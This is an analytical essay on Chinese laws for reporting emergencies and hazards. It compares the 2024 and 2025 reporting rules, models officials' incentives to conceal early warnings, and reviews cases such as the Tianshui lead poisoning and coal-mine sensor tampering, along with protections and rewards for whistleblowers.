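| | Emergency Response Law (2024) | Public Health Emergency Response Law (2025) |
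|---|---|---|
| Who must report online | Local governments, where conditions permit | Medical institutions and their staff on duty |
| Trigger for the online report | An emergency, a public alert, or an imminent social security event | An actual or possible emergency, or a situation listed in national reporting rules |
| Time limit | No limit in hours | Two hours |
| Route to national departments | No automatic copy | Local health departments report to them and to the next level at the same time |
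| Reports that prove mistaken | No express exemption from liability | No legal liability |

The most important change is who makes the first entry. Article 30 gives the duty to report to medical institutions and their staff, so a doctor who suspects an emergency has a personal duty to report it and need not wait for the county government to classify the event. If the online system is unavailable, they report to the local CDC by telephone, fax or similar means. Testing laboratories also have two hours, but they report to the local CDC instead of using the online system.

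The local CDC must investigate at once. If it finds that an emergency has occurred or may occur, it tells the health and disease control departments at its own level and the CDC above it. Those departments must immediately inform their own government, their counterparts one level up and the two national departments responsible (Article 33). The Infectious Diseases Law sets a similar route for new and unexplained infectious diseases, and gives the CDC two hours to check a report and pass it on. On paper, news of such a disease should reach national departments a little over four hours after a doctor discovers it.

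Both laws forbid anyone to interfere with a report, and both exempt people and organisations from legal liability for reporting if an investigation finds that there was no emergency or outbreak. This protection for honest mistakes matters most for unfamiliar diseases, where most reports will be false alarms. Article 32 of the public health law does not mention honesty, but Article 59 punishes people who deliberately invent information about an emergency. In Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025), Wang Yue, a law professor at Peking University, said that the reporting provisions encourage people to come forward.

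The law also spreads monitoring beyond hospitals. Article 28 requires local governments to build a network of monitoring posts in places such as schools, nurseries, care homes, pharmacies, online health companies, airports, food markets and sewage works. A cluster of sick children or a surge in fever medicine sales might reveal an outbreak even if hospitals did not report it.

Some of the old weaknesses could survive. The two-hour deadline starts when a doctor discovers a possible emergency, so a doctor who is unsure can claim not to have discovered one yet. The law leaves the detailed reporting rules to national health officials, and those rules will determine how clearly a doctor can recognise an unexplained illness as reportable. The law does not expressly abolish hospital expert committees, though a committee that blocked a report would have trouble justifying this under the ban on interference.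 The local CDC still makes the first check, as local investigators did in Wuhan. Higher levels can now see the hospital's entry during that check, so they can question the result if they are paying attention.

Direct online reporting is also limited to the health system. A factory or school that discovers a possible public health emergency on its premises must report immediately to the local CDC and the regulator for its industry, but Article 30 does not give it access to the online system.

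## What happens to those who report late, lie or conceal?

Even with online forms and instruments, a person usually decides whether to make the first report, so reporting depends heavily on what that person risks by keeping quiet. The revised Emergency Response Law bans more ways of withholding information than the 2007 text did, but its penalties cover much less than it bans. An official who hides a danger faces discipline under this law only if the concealment has consequences, and the law sets no fine for an organisation that fails to report.

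### The ban in Article 61

The second paragraph of Article 61 of the revised law requires emergency reports to be prompt, objective and truthful, and repeats the old ban on late, false, concealed and omitted reports. It also newly bans instructing others to delay, falsify or conceal a report, and obstructing another person's report. Tang presented the new bans as a way to open up information channels. They apply to "relevant" organisations and people, so they can cover a plant manager who silences an engineer as well as a mayor who silences a county head.

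The law does not define the four failures, but China's work-safety penalty rules define them for accidents. A late report misses the deadline. An omitted report leaves something out through negligence, while a false report deliberately misstates the facts. Concealment means hiding an accident that has already happened. These definitions may explain why the ban on instructing others does not cover omitted reports. A superior who tells someone to leave out a fact is asking for a false or concealed report, because the omission would be deliberate. The definition of concealment covers only past accidents, whereas Article 61 refers more loosely to "emergency information", which could include a warning, although the article does not expressly say so.

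The Chinese verb for instructing, 授意, means letting someone know what one wants, so a hint could break the ban. But a hint is hard to prove, especially one made in conversation. The ban does not cover officials who keep quiet because they guess their superiors want them to, which Yang thought may have happened in Wuhan.

The new wording probably would not have covered the best-known failures in Wuhan. The city's demand for secrecy did not stop hospitals from reporting to the health commission, Li Wenliang was not reporting to higher authorities, and the narrow case definition would have broken the ban only if investigators chose it to hide cases. The ban better fits cases such as a hospital director ordering a doctor not to enter a patient in the reporting network.

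### Penalties in the Emergency Response Law

Article 95 applies to local governments and to government departments at county level and above. If one of them neglects its legal duties or performs them badly, the authority above it orders it to correct the failure. Individual leaders and staff face discipline only in nine listed situations. One of these covers late, false, concealed or omitted reports, instructing others to misreport, obstructing reports, and passing on or publishing false information, but only if the conduct "caused consequences" (造成后果).

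The law does not specify what counts as a consequence. A disciplinary body could read the word broadly, to include a delayed rescue or a missed chance to evacuate, or narrowly, to mean injury or damage. Either way, an official who hides a warning escapes discipline under this provision if no consequence follows.

This condition does not apply to every offence in the article. An official who disobeys a higher government's command during an emergency, or who is slow to return requisitioned property, can face discipline even if no harm results. On the text alone, it is therefore easier to discipline an official for returning a requisitioned truck late than for concealing a tank leak that caused no harm.

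The harm condition was already in the 2007 law, and both drafts of the revision kept it. Wei's comparison shows that the drafts required the authorities to discipline officials according to the circumstances. The final text instead lists factors to weigh: the causes of the emergency, its consequences, how officials handled it and how far the individual was at fault. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee explained in June 2024 that penalties should fit the fault because emergencies are often urgent. It said this would encourage officials to take responsibility when they have to improvise.

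That is a good reason to be lenient with someone who orders the wrong evacuation during a flood, but a weaker one for someone who hid the flood warning. The consequences of a reporting failure now affect both whether an official is disciplined and how severely. The authorities could also count a prompt report in an official's favour when judging how he handled the emergency, but the article does not require them to.

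Article 96 covers organisations, including firms. It lists four failures:

- not taking required precautions, so that an emergency graded large or worse occurs;
- not removing a known hazard in time, with the same result;
- not keeping emergency supplies and equipment ready, so that such an emergency occurs or an emergency does more harm;
- not organising a rescue promptly, with serious consequences.

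The authorities can close a business that breaks any of these four rules, suspend or revoke its licence and fine it 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in exceptionally serious cases. The 2021 draft set a minimum fine of 1 million yuan, according to Wei's comparison, but lawmakers had reduced it by the second draft. If another law sets a heavier penalty for the same conduct, the heavier one applies. None of the four rules covers failure to report, so a firm that finds a hazard, tells nobody and suffers no accident has not broken them, even if it has broken its duty to report.

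Under Article 97, anyone who makes up and spreads false information about an emergency, or spreads it knowing that it is false, receives a warning and an order to correct it, even if it causes no harm. The measures are harsher if the consequences are serious. Honest mistakes are not an offence under this article. But a worried employee may notice that the law can punish a deliberate false alarm that hurts nobody, while it punishes an official's deliberate silence only if it has consequences.

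### What other laws add

Other laws fill some of these gaps, mostly for accidents that have already happened. The Work Safety Law, last amended in 2021, punishes heads of firms who hide accidents, and the State Council's 2007 accident regulations also fine the firm. Article 139-1 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to fail to report a safety accident or to lie about it. Public officials are also subject to a 2020 law on administrative discipline, and Party members to the Party's disciplinary regulations. The table compares their main provisions.

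| Rule | Conduct | Penalty | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law, Article 95 | Officials' reporting failures, instructing others, obstruction | Discipline | Consequences |
| Work Safety Law, Article 110 | Head of a firm conceals, falsifies or delays an accident report | Demotion or dismissal, and a fine of 60–100% of the previous year's income | An accident |
| 2007 accident regulations, Article 36 | Firm conceals or falsifies an accident report | Fine of 1–5 million yuan | An accident |
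| Criminal Law, Article 139-1 | Person with a duty to report stays silent or lies | Up to three years in prison, or three to seven in especially serious cases | An accident, a delayed rescue and serious circumstances |
| Criminal Law, Article 134-1 | Disabling safety monitors, or altering or hiding their data | Up to one year in prison | A real danger of deaths or other serious consequences |
| Administrative discipline law | Deception at work | From a warning to dismissal | Bad consequences or a bad influence |
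| Party disciplinary regulations | Not reporting, or not reporting truthfully, to superiors | From a warning to probation within the Party | Serious damage or a serious bad influence |

For a firm, the large penalties come from work-safety law. A plant that conceals a fatal accident can be fined up to 5 million yuan, five times the highest fine in Article 96, and its head can lose a year's income. These penalties are probably a strong reason to report a death, but they do not apply to a firm that conceals a hazard before any accident.

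Article 139-1 applies only if a prosecutor can show that an accident occurred, that the silence or lie delayed the rescue, and that the circumstances were serious. If everyone died at once and no rescue could have helped, concealing the accident may not meet this test, though other offences could still apply.

The disciplinary rules for officials and Party members are looser. They allow discipline without physical harm, because a "bad influence" can mean public anger or damage to the government's reputation. Such discipline often happens because a scandal became public, which gives officials another reason to keep problems quiet. The Party regulations also set heavier punishments for anyone who encourages or forces subordinates to give superiors false information. The ban on instructing others to misreport is newer in the Emergency Response Law than in the rules that govern officials' careers.

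Only Article 134-1, added to the Criminal Law in 2020, clearly applies before an accident. It covers people who tamper with safety monitors or their data at work, if this creates a real danger of serious harm, even if no harm occurs. But it protects only information that a monitor records, so it doesn't cover a manager who keeps quiet about something no instrument measures.

Harm also affects the size of ordinary administrative penalties. The Ministry of Emergency Management's penalty measures, *安全生产违法行为行政处罚办法* (2025), in force since 1 February 2026, require regulators to match a penalty to the facts, nature, circumstances and social harm of the violation. This is a normal principle of fairness, but it means that concealing a problem before it has hurt anyone will often look like a minor offence.

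### Why hiding an early sign can pay

A simple model shows why the harm condition matters. Suppose an official learns of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Reporting it has a cost, such as an inspection, lost production, an angry superior or embarrassment if the alarm is false. Under Article 95, concealing it leads to punishment only if harm follows and someone then traces it to the concealment. An official who considers nothing else will therefore conceal the danger when:

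**cost of reporting > chance of exposure × chance of harm × penalty**

Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reporting is 5, the chance of exposure is 0.5, the chance of harm is 0.1 and the penalty is 50. If the law punishes concealment only when harm follows, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × 50 = 2.5. That is half the cost of reporting, which gives an incentive to conceal. If the law punished concealment whether or not harm followed, the expected penalty would be 0.5 × 50 = 25, five times the cost of reporting, and the incentive would be to report.

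The next table varies only the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Expected penalty with the harm condition | Expected penalty without it | Cheaper choice with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | Report |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 | Conceal |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 | Conceal |

With the harm condition, the law deters concealment least when the danger looks unlikely, as it typically does early on, when the signs are usually ambiguous. For a danger with a 1% chance of causing harm, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to more than 1,000 to make reporting worthwhile. Officials have only one career to lose, so heavier penalties alone cannot deter them from hiding unlikely disasters. Those disasters may be the worst ones, but the size of the possible harm affects this calculation only if it increases the penalty.

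The model assumes that concealment is equally likely to be exposed whether or not harm occurs, which favors dropping the harm condition. But deaths attract investigators, while a danger that caused no harm may leave no trace. Suppose the chance of exposure is 0.8 if harm occurs and 0.05 if it does not. With the harm condition, the expected penalty for concealment is 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4, so an official still does better by concealing. Without the condition, cases where no harm occurs add 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.25, which raises the expected penalty to 6.25 and makes reporting the better choice. If the chance of exposure without harm is only 0.02, however, the expected penalty is 4.9 and the official again does better by concealing. Removing the harm condition therefore works only if inspectors, employees or instruments have a reasonable chance of revealing what an official hid.

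Coal mining has both kinds of rule. *检测报告造假属于重大事故隐患* (Guangde emergency management bureau, 2025) describes a 2023 case in which inspectors found that a mine's chief engineer had signed fire-monitoring reports for 20 and 21 April, although the monitoring data ended on 28 March. Under the coal industry's criteria, the false record itself counted as a major accident hazard, so regulators could act without waiting for a fire.

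Remote monitoring can make such cases easier to find. Shaanxi's emergency management department, 陕西省应急管理厅, says officials in Xianyang noticed odd methane readings from a mine on a remote system in September 2025. They visited the mine and found that almost six hours of gas data were missing from 28 August, when workers had been adjusting the ventilation and moving sensors. The mine had not taken the required manual readings, and a camera was pointing the wrong way. The department blamed poor management, not deliberate concealment. Regulators fined the mine, although the published account mentions no accident. Missing methane data is easy to notice because regulators know there should be a reading, but they have no similar way to notice a worry that an engineer never wrote down.

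Reporting can also expose officials to punishment for their own failures, because Article 95 separately punishes those whose neglect of precautions leads to an emergency. If this raised what an official loses by reporting from 5 to 25, it would cancel the whole benefit of dropping the harm condition in the first example. Heavier penalties for accidents can therefore make people more careful but less willing to report what has already gone wrong.

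The model leaves out other reasons why people report or fail to report. Many people report dangers because they think it is their duty or do not want anyone to die. Reporting may also prevent the harm, which benefits the person who reports it. Others, like most of the doctors in the Anhui study, don't recognise a danger, so a penalty for concealment does little to make them report it. Officials may also move to another post before the harm appears, which makes a future penalty less of a deterrent. The model is most useful for comparing rules and cannot predict how many officials will lie.

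### Do tougher targets bring honest figures?

China has tried to make officials take accidents more seriously by tying their careers to the number of deaths. In 2004 it gave each province ceilings for different categories of accidental death, and officials who exceeded a ceiling risked their promotions. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) examined reported deaths around these ceilings. In every category, the number of provinces reporting a given total changed abruptly at the ceiling. Safer workplaces and roads alone should still have left some provinces slightly over the ceiling and others slightly under it. Fisman and Wang interpret the abrupt change as a sign of manipulation.

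An official could stay under the ceiling by hiding a death, moving it to another category or reporting it the next year. The break at the ceiling is strong evidence that the figures were not simply honest counts, because there is no reason for accidents to stop at an administrative limit. It does not show which method officials used or how many deaths they hid. Ghanem and Zhang found the same kind of break in cities' air pollution reports.

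The targets may also have saved lives. Fisman and Wang found larger declines in accidental deaths in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives as well. But these are reported deaths, so some of the difference could come from city officials also manipulating the figures. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone designing incentives for safety inspectors should expect them both to improve safety and to manipulate the measure of their performance.

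The ceilings punished officials for having too many deaths, not for concealing them as Article 95 does, so the study does not show that penalties for concealment fail. It suggests that such penalties will have to outweigh the incentive to conceal that targets give the same officials. An official near the ceiling could lose a promotion by reporting one more death, but would face no penalty for concealing it unless someone found out.

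We cannot tell from national accident statistics how officials have balanced these risks since the revision. Recorded accidents fell by 9.4% in 2025 and deaths by 7.7%, according to 环球网's *2025年我国重特大事故为个位数 今年将深化重点行业领域全链条专项整治* (2026), a report on the national emergency management conference, but either fewer accidents or more concealment would produce this decline. According to the same report, government departments found 4.9 major hazards per thousand inspections in early 2024 and 87.7 by the end of the period, almost 18 times as many. Workplaces are very unlikely to have become 18 times as dangerous in two years, so inspectors were probably looking harder or counting more things. If so, the earlier figure missed or excluded many hazards.

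### Lead poisoning in Tianshui

The best-documented reporting failure since the revised law took effect concerns a private kindergarten in Tianshui, a city in Gansu province. The provincial government's report, which the newspaper 重庆日报 (2025) printed in full, found that cooks had put industrial pigments in the children's food about six times a month since May 2024. The principal wanted more colourful meals to attract pupils. The yellow pigment was about 21% lead, and samples of two dishes contained more than 2,000 times the legal limit of lead. Tests eventually found abnormal lead levels in 247 of the 251 children.

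The city's Second People's Hospital had evidence long before that. Between May 2024 and June 2025, it found abnormal lead levels in seven children from the kindergarten. One child had a first abnormal result in November 2024 and five more abnormal results in the following six months. Nobody connected the cases or warned the kindergarten. In two cases, laboratory staff lowered the results, from 440.14 to 103 micrograms per litre and from 292.37 to 42.37. The report found that the laboratory had altered lead results before. It criticised staff for changing figures when they should have repeated the tests, but did not establish that anyone had told them to protect the kindergarten.

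According to *8 held after children found with abnormal blood lead levels* (Ma and Zhou, 2025), the district's market regulator and police were told about the children on 1 July 2025. When police entered the kindergarten that day, two cooks hid the remaining pigment. The provincial CDC tested 267 blood samples on 2 and 3 July and got badly wrong results. Its staff had let the samples stand for two hours and forty minutes, until the blood separated, and then tested only the upper layer of plasma. According to the report, this was a serious breach of procedure, and the centre later tried to avoid responsibility and obstructed the investigation.

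The laboratory falsified two records and overlooked a pattern in the others, and the provincial centre produced bad data and then obstructed investigators. Zou (2025) wrote in *Lead exposure prompts school food safety inspections*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily, that local authorities and a hospital had reportedly covered up the case together. The provincial report supports charges of falsification and obstruction, but it does not describe an agreement between the local authorities and the hospital.

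The provincial authorities opened disciplinary investigations into 17 people: five from the district, seven from the provincial CDC and five from the hospital. They also began accountability proceedings against ten senior officials, including the head of the provincial health commission and Tianshui's Party secretary and mayor. Some of the district officials were suspected of accepting gifts or bribes from the kindergarten's investor or others, so corruption as well as fear may explain why inspectors noticed nothing.

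The provincial report criticises the hospital under medical regulations and does not cite the Emergency Response Law. That law would have been awkward to use, because Article 95 covers governments and their departments, and a public hospital is neither, while Article 96 covers organisations but contains no reporting offence. It is also unclear when a slow poisoning becomes a "sudden" event. The two-hour reporting duty in the 2025 public health law would now fit such a case better, although someone must still notice that the patients have something in common.

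The senior officials faced proceedings for failures of management and supervision after hundreds of children had been harmed. The case therefore shows that a scandal can end careers, but gives little evidence about whether anyone would have been punished for hiding the first abnormal test. Public attention may also have mattered. China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, noted that the unusually frank report came after weeks of heated online discussion.

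There were false lead tests in China before the Tianshui case. Human Rights Watch (2011) accused officials in Henan, Yunnan, Shaanxi and Hunan of restricting tests, withholding or falsifying results and denying children treatment in areas polluted by industry. Those officials had polluting industries to protect, but in Tianshui the source was a single kindergarten, so this kind of failure can happen without a large local industry.

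### Coal mines and the problem of counting

In several coal mine cases, workers or managers suppressed or ignored a danger before the authorities learned of it. Mines in the southwestern city of Liupanshui covered their gas sensors and made up reports, according to Beijing Daily's *蒙蔽瓦斯探头 编造虚假报告 矿山致命隐患根源何在？* (2026), which carried an investigation by the state broadcaster. An automatic system sends whatever its sensor detects, so a covered sensor can give safe readings while gas builds up around it.

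People ignored warning signs before two fatal mine accidents in December 2025. At a mine in Jixi, in the northeast, workers kept digging after signs that water was about to break through, and the flood killed five people. Investigators referred three managers to the police and recommended discipline for 27 other people, including some in local regulators and the district government, according to 孙's *黑龙江鸡西大通沟煤矿“12·21”较大水害事故调查报告发布* (2026). Three days later, an outburst of coal and gas killed seven people at a mine in Zhenxiong, in the southwest. An earlier gas incident should have led the mine to treat the coal seam as prone to outbursts, but it kept tunnelling without removing the danger. Investigators recommended action against 40 people, according to 第一财经's *云南镇雄大营煤矿“12·24”较大煤与瓦斯突出事故调查报告公布 40名责任人被追责问责* (2026).

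The published findings on these two accidents do not accuse anyone of concealment, so neither accident should count as a concealment case. Both show how much of the punishment comes after deaths. If the water had not broken through in Jixi, there would have been no accident to investigate, and the decision to keep digging might have gone unnoticed.

Known cases cannot show how often officials or firms conceal dangers, because nobody knows what share of concealments investigators catch. Suppose they expose ten in a year. If they catch half of all cases, there were 20, and if they catch one in twenty, there were 200. A rise from ten to fifteen could mean either more concealment or better detection. Calculating a rate would also require the number of occasions on which someone had a danger to report, which nobody records. The cases that come to light are also unusual, because they often involve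 sick children, dead miners or missing data that a regulator expected to receive. Hidden early signs that never led to harm are the least likely to be discovered.

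## How are people who report dangers protected and rewarded?

An employee may be the only person who can reveal a danger that a firm or an official has hidden, and she may risk her job by doing so. Whether she speaks up depends partly on how the law treats hazard reporters, meaning employees or members of the public who tell the authorities or an employer about a danger or a failure of duty. The revised Emergency Response Law offers them confidentiality in some cases, but it sets no penalty for retaliation and no reward amounts. China's workplace safety rules go considerably further, mainly for those who report dangers in mines, factories and similar workplaces.

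### Complaints and rewards under the revised law

Article 9 of the revised law requires the state to set up a complaints system and publish a single set of ways to file complaints. Any person or organisation may complain to the "relevant" governments and departments about a failure to carry out emergency duties properly. The body that receives the complaint must immediately arrange an investigation and tell the complainant the result "in an appropriate manner". If the complaint is outside its responsibilities, it must promptly pass it on. It must also keep the complainant's information confidential and protect their lawful rights and interests. The article sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and gives the complainant no way to challenge the result.

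Because Tang proposed the system to supervise officials, it is designed for accusations and suits warnings less well. If the worker at the chemical plant tells the county that a valve is dripping, she is reporting an abnormal sign under Article 60, which does not mention confidentiality. If she adds that her manager knew about the leak and refused to fix it, she is also complaining about a failure of duty, and Article 9 protects her identity. She can be sure of confidentiality only if she accuses someone, but early on she may not know whether anyone has done anything wrong.

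Other articles partly fill this gap. Under Article 85, personal information obtained in emergency work may be used only for that work, and Article 99 provides penalties for violations. An official who gave the worker's name to her manager as a favour would probably break this rule, but he could argue that he had to mention her to check the leak. Confidentiality also has practical limits, because a manager can often guess who reported a problem that only three people knew about.

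Wei's comparison shows that both drafts listed whom people could complain about: local governments, residents' and villagers' committees, "relevant" organisations and their staff. The final text drops this list, which may widen the right to complain to cover national ministries, for example. But it also names "relevant" governments instead of "higher" ones as recipients, so it does not expressly prevent a county government from handling a complaint about itself. A complainant can still write to the province, but the province may decide that the county is responsible and send the complaint back. The legislature's published reports on the bill do not explain why the recipient changed. Lawmakers may have wanted to spare higher governments from dealing with every complaint about a village committee, but the drafts would have better protected people who distrusted local officials.

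The duty to protect complainants applies to the governments and departments that handle complaints. The law does not expressly forbid employers to dismiss or demote a complainant. An authority that leaks a complainant's name breaks Article 9, and its superiors can order it to correct the failure. However, Article 95 provides for disciplining individual officials in nine situations, and neither leaks nor retaliation is among them. The Criminal Law punishes state officials who abuse their power to retaliate against complainants, but that offence does not cover a private manager who retaliates by giving an engineer a bad appraisal.

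The law also lacks the good-faith protection for honest but mistaken reports that the 2025 public health law provides in health emergencies.

Article 15 provides for commendation and rewards, under national rules, for people and organisations that make outstanding contributions to emergency work. It does not mention reporting, set amounts or specify who decides what counts as outstanding, so an employee deciding whether to report a danger cannot tell from it whether she would receive anything. The article suits rescuers better than people who report hazards, because a rescuer's contribution is visible. If an early warning works, there is no disaster to prove its value, and officials may conclude that the danger was never serious.

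### False information and early warnings

A person who warns colleagues or the public is also subject to the rules on false information. Article 7 forbids anyone to make up false information about an emergency or to spread it intentionally. Article 97 punishes only deliberate falsehoods, but if the consequences are serious, the authorities can suspend the offender's business or revoke its licence.

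Lawmakers added "intentionally" to Article 7 in the 2023 draft but did not explain why in their published reports. The change did not alter whom this law punishes, because the penalty article required knowledge in both drafts and the final text. It did remove a mismatch in the first draft, under which someone who passed on an honest mistake would have broken the law without facing a penalty under it. An official could have cited the general ban in Article 7 when telling that person to keep quiet.

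"Intentionally" is still ambiguous, because a doctor who forwards a message he believes intends to spread the message but not a falsehood. Article 97 supports the more lenient reading because it requires the person to know that the information is false. On that reading, Li Wenliang's message would not have been punishable, since the official investigation did not find that he knew any of it to be false. But the police reprimanded Li, and Article 102 leaves public-order penalties and criminal prosecution to other laws. Whether someone who gives an honest warning is protected therefore also depends on how the police apply those laws.

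Article 7 requires the authorities to promptly publish accurate information when false or incomplete information could affect social stability or disrupt the economy. For warnings that are partly wrong, this is a better remedy than punishing the people who gave them, because early warnings are nearly always incomplete. But a local government may not yet know the facts, or may call a warning false because the warning is embarrassing.

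Critics of the revision mostly worried about the press. In Dang's *China's emergency law amendment may curb media reporting on disasters and accidents*, experts feared the draft could restrict coverage, though media analysts said much would depend on enforcement. One former academic argued that the law should guarantee the media's right to interview people and publish information, and the government's right to release it. In Aw's *Revised Chinese law sparks concerns over tighter news reporting controls during emergencies* (2024), Chinese reporters also expected tighter control. A reporter at a Beijing newspaper said the real aim was to promote the official account and stop journalists from speaking to those most affected. Another said police in Suzhou had asked him to leave while he was covering a fatal stabbing. He expected this to continue because officials could say such incidents were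 not emergencies.

Part of the concern may come from how one phrase was translated. Aw's article quotes the new law as directing local governments to support the media in "control of discussions". The Chinese term, 舆论监督, normally means press and public scrutiny of those in power, so this passage supports critical reporting. But the same sentence also directs governments to "guide" the media, and officials who want to control coverage could cite that wording.

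The State Council Information Office told Aw that the critics had misunderstood the law and that its provisions were meant to protect journalists' right to conduct interviews. The semi-official All China Journalists' Association called the concerns "unnecessary" and expected the direct reporting system to speed up the release of information. That is doubtful, because the system sends information to higher levels of government but does not require them to publish it. A reporter at a state-owned media group defended official briefings on more practical grounds, saying that one person's account may be unrepresentative and that press conferences help small newspapers cover emergencies. Banning deliberate falsehoods is also reasonable, since a made-up evacuation order could get people killed.

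The incidents the reporters described all happened before the revised law took effect. In March 2024, for example, local officials in Hebei shoved reporters from the state broadcaster during a live report on a deadly gas explosion, and city officials later apologised. These cases show that officials obstructed reporting without needing the new law, but not whether the law has made this worse. As worded, the ban on false information threatens honest people less than critics feared, but a cautious employee may still keep quiet if she doubts that the police would believe she was honest.

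Someone who reports a danger takes less risk by telling only the authorities, because a private report to a government office is not normally "spreading" information. The law separately bans false reports, but an honest mistake should not count as one if officials follow the work-safety definition, which requires a deliberate misstatement. The lower risk encourages people to use official channels, which is reasonable if the authorities act quickly. If they do not, colleagues who could have taken precautions may not be warned.

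### Reporting workplace dangers to the state

Workplace safety has a more developed system. The Work Safety Law requires regulators to publish a telephone number, postal address or online platform for tip-offs. Article 73, as quoted in Shizuishan's explanation of its reward rules, also requires them to record in writing what they verify. It requires a government at county level or above to organise the check if a tip-off involves deaths. National reward rules issued in 2018 allow anyone to report major hazards and safety violations, so they cover dangers that have not yet caused an accident.

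Hou reported in *Whistleblowers to get better rewards* (2020) that people received 15% of the fine that resulted from their tip-off (30,000 yuan for a fine of 200,000), subject to a minimum. The Ministry of Emergency Management was then proposing to give company insiders better protection and higher rewards, which could exceed 300,000 yuan. Large rewards make sense for insiders, who know more than passers-by and have more to lose. But a fine is a poor measure of a warning's value, because a danger that nobody created on purpose may lead to a small fine or none.

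Chongqing's 2021 list of rewards avoids this problem by setting fixed amounts for particular violations. For hazardous chemicals, it offers 10,000 yuan for reporting that a firm has not properly tested, assessed or monitored a major source of danger, 3,000 yuan for a gas alarm that is not working normally, and 1,000 yuan for staff working without adequate safety training. Employees can see the amount in advance, and the reward does not depend on anyone having been hurt. However, a fixed list works only for problems that regulators have already thought of.

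The Ministry of Emergency Management's 2023 guidance on tip-offs sets out how regulators should handle them. It is much more specific than Article 9.

| | Emergency Response Law, Article 9 | Workplace safety guidance, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What people can report | Failures of emergency duties | Major hazards and safety violations |
| Time limit for the investigation | Must start immediately, no deadline for finishing | 60 days, with an extension of up to 30 days in complex cases |
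| Answer to the reporter | The result, in an appropriate manner | The finding, a summary of the check, the decision and whether a reward is due |
| Challenging the result | No procedure | 10 days to object, then a review within 30 days |
| Identity | Confidential | A work secret that officials must not reveal to the person or firm concerned |
| Leaks | No specific penalty | Liability for officials who break the rules, and for leaks that lead to retaliation |

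Under the guidance, regulators should check reports from employees, and reports of major hazards or concealed accidents, as soon as possible. The guidance also encourages them to set up ways to trace leaks. Firms must not tear down the notices explaining how workers can contact a regulator. But people who make up or distort facts to harm others can be held liable if this has bad consequences. This protects firms from malicious rivals, though some employees may worry that their mistakes will be treated as distortions.

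The Work Safety Law (Article 54) also forbids employers to cut an employee's pay or benefits, or end her contract, because she criticised the firm's safety or reported it to the authorities. The Emergency Response Law has no equivalent rule. Article 54 does not mention subtler retaliation, such as moving an employee to a worse shift or not renewing her contract. An employee also has to show why her employer acted, and a firm can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

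People can file a tip-off in the ministry's national online system, but under the guidance, the regulator responsible for the area normally investigates. The higher regulator must follow up on cases it passes down, and regulators at city level or above can take over a case. National officials can therefore learn of a report, but local officials usually decide whether it is true. Under a more restrictive draft rule from Daye, a city in Hubei, people are asked to report to the city first and to go up one level at a time if the city rejects the report or does not handle it promptly.

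In Henan, people can scan a code to see a list of common problems to report, then track the check and the reward, according to 郑州晚报's *60日内完成举报事项核查处理工作* (2025). Shanxi's June 2026 reward rules for mines encourage reports from employees and from the parents, spouses and children of people killed in accidents. These relatives have a strong reason to expose a concealed death, and the mine cannot fire them unless they work there. Shanxi cites the Emergency Response Law as one legal basis for its rules, so officials who want a detailed reward scheme can use the general law to support it.

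The 2023 guidance covers about fifteen industries, including coal mining, chemicals, medicines, fireworks and textiles, but not software or AI. Regulators may refuse reports that do not identify anyone or contain no specific violation. The guidance does accept reports of major hazards, but regulators judge these by criteria written for each industry. Beijing's draft reward rules (2026) also use published criteria to define a major hazard. In an industry without such criteria, a regulator would find it hard to verify and reward even a sincere report of an unfamiliar danger.

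### Rewards inside firms

In 2024, the State Council's Work Safety Committee issued an opinion asking firms to reward employees who report hazards to their own managers. 刘 (2024) reported in the newspaper Legal Daily that high-risk businesses, including mines, chemical plants, builders, and transport and power companies, were to have reward schemes by the end of June 2025, and firms in other industries by the end of that year. Employees can report unsafe behaviour, equipment, surroundings or management. Higher levels of government assess whether lower ones have carried out the policy.

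Li Haowen, an official at the Ministry of Emergency Management, told 刘 that an internal report is open and lets the firm fix the problem quickly, whereas a tip-off to the state is secret and puts the firm on the defensive. If inspectors later find the same hazard, he said, they should not penalise the firm under the existing rules. This means the firm loses less by admitting a problem. But openness helps only if managers want to know about the danger. An employee who suspects them of hiding it needs the secret channel, and the 2023 guidance confirms that she may go to the government if the firm does not fix a major hazard she has reported.

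The ministry later published twelve examples, described in *应急管理部公布12个生产经营单位事故隐患内部报告奖励案例* (唐, 2025). In the first, an employee of a food company in Liaoning received 2,000 yuan for finding a stray cat stuck on a transformer, where it could have caused a short circuit or fire. A gas worker in Heilongjiang received 3,000 yuan for finding a leak at a customer's home, and a petrochemical worker in Jiangsu received 5,000 yuan for noticing a dripping propane pipe. Across all twelve cases, the rewards ranged from 500 to 6,000 yuan, with a median of 2,000.

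Some of these employees acted on very early signs. At a methanol unit in Xinjiang, a worker reported an intermittent strange noise from a tower, and an inspection found a leak. The firm paid the worker 2,000 yuan. But most of the cases concern faulty equipment, and in none did the employee accuse senior managers of hiding something. The ministry also chose these cases as good examples, so they show how the schemes can work but not how they usually work.

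Figures from Liaoning suggest that typical rewards are much smaller. By August 2024, according to 刘, 7,529 firms there had schemes and had fixed 37,305 hazards that employees reported, about five per firm. The firms had paid 1.606 million yuan in rewards since March, or about 43 yuan per hazard. Many of the problems were presumably minor, and a small reward may be enough for reporting a missing sign. Employees used the schemes, but these figures don't show how many of the hazards they would have reported anyway, or whether accidents fell as a result.

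A state-owned oil refinery in Jinan started its scheme earlier, in 2011. Its general manager told 刘 that employees had reported 642 hazards since 2021, and that 62 of these reports had directly prevented accidents. The second figure depends on the refinery's judgement of what would have happened without the reports. Neither Liaoning's figures nor the refinery's include the number of people who suffered for reporting, which would be the most useful measure of whether employees are protected.

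Small internal rewards can encourage people to report a loose wire, but they cannot make up for a real risk of retaliation. Suppose an employee earns 8,000 yuan a month and would be out of work for six months if she were dismissed. A 5% chance of dismissal then costs her 2,400 yuan on average, more than the median reward in the ministry's examples. A payment of 43 yuan would compensate her only if the chance were below about 0.1%, while a reward of 30,000 yuan from the state would compensate her even if the chance were 60%.

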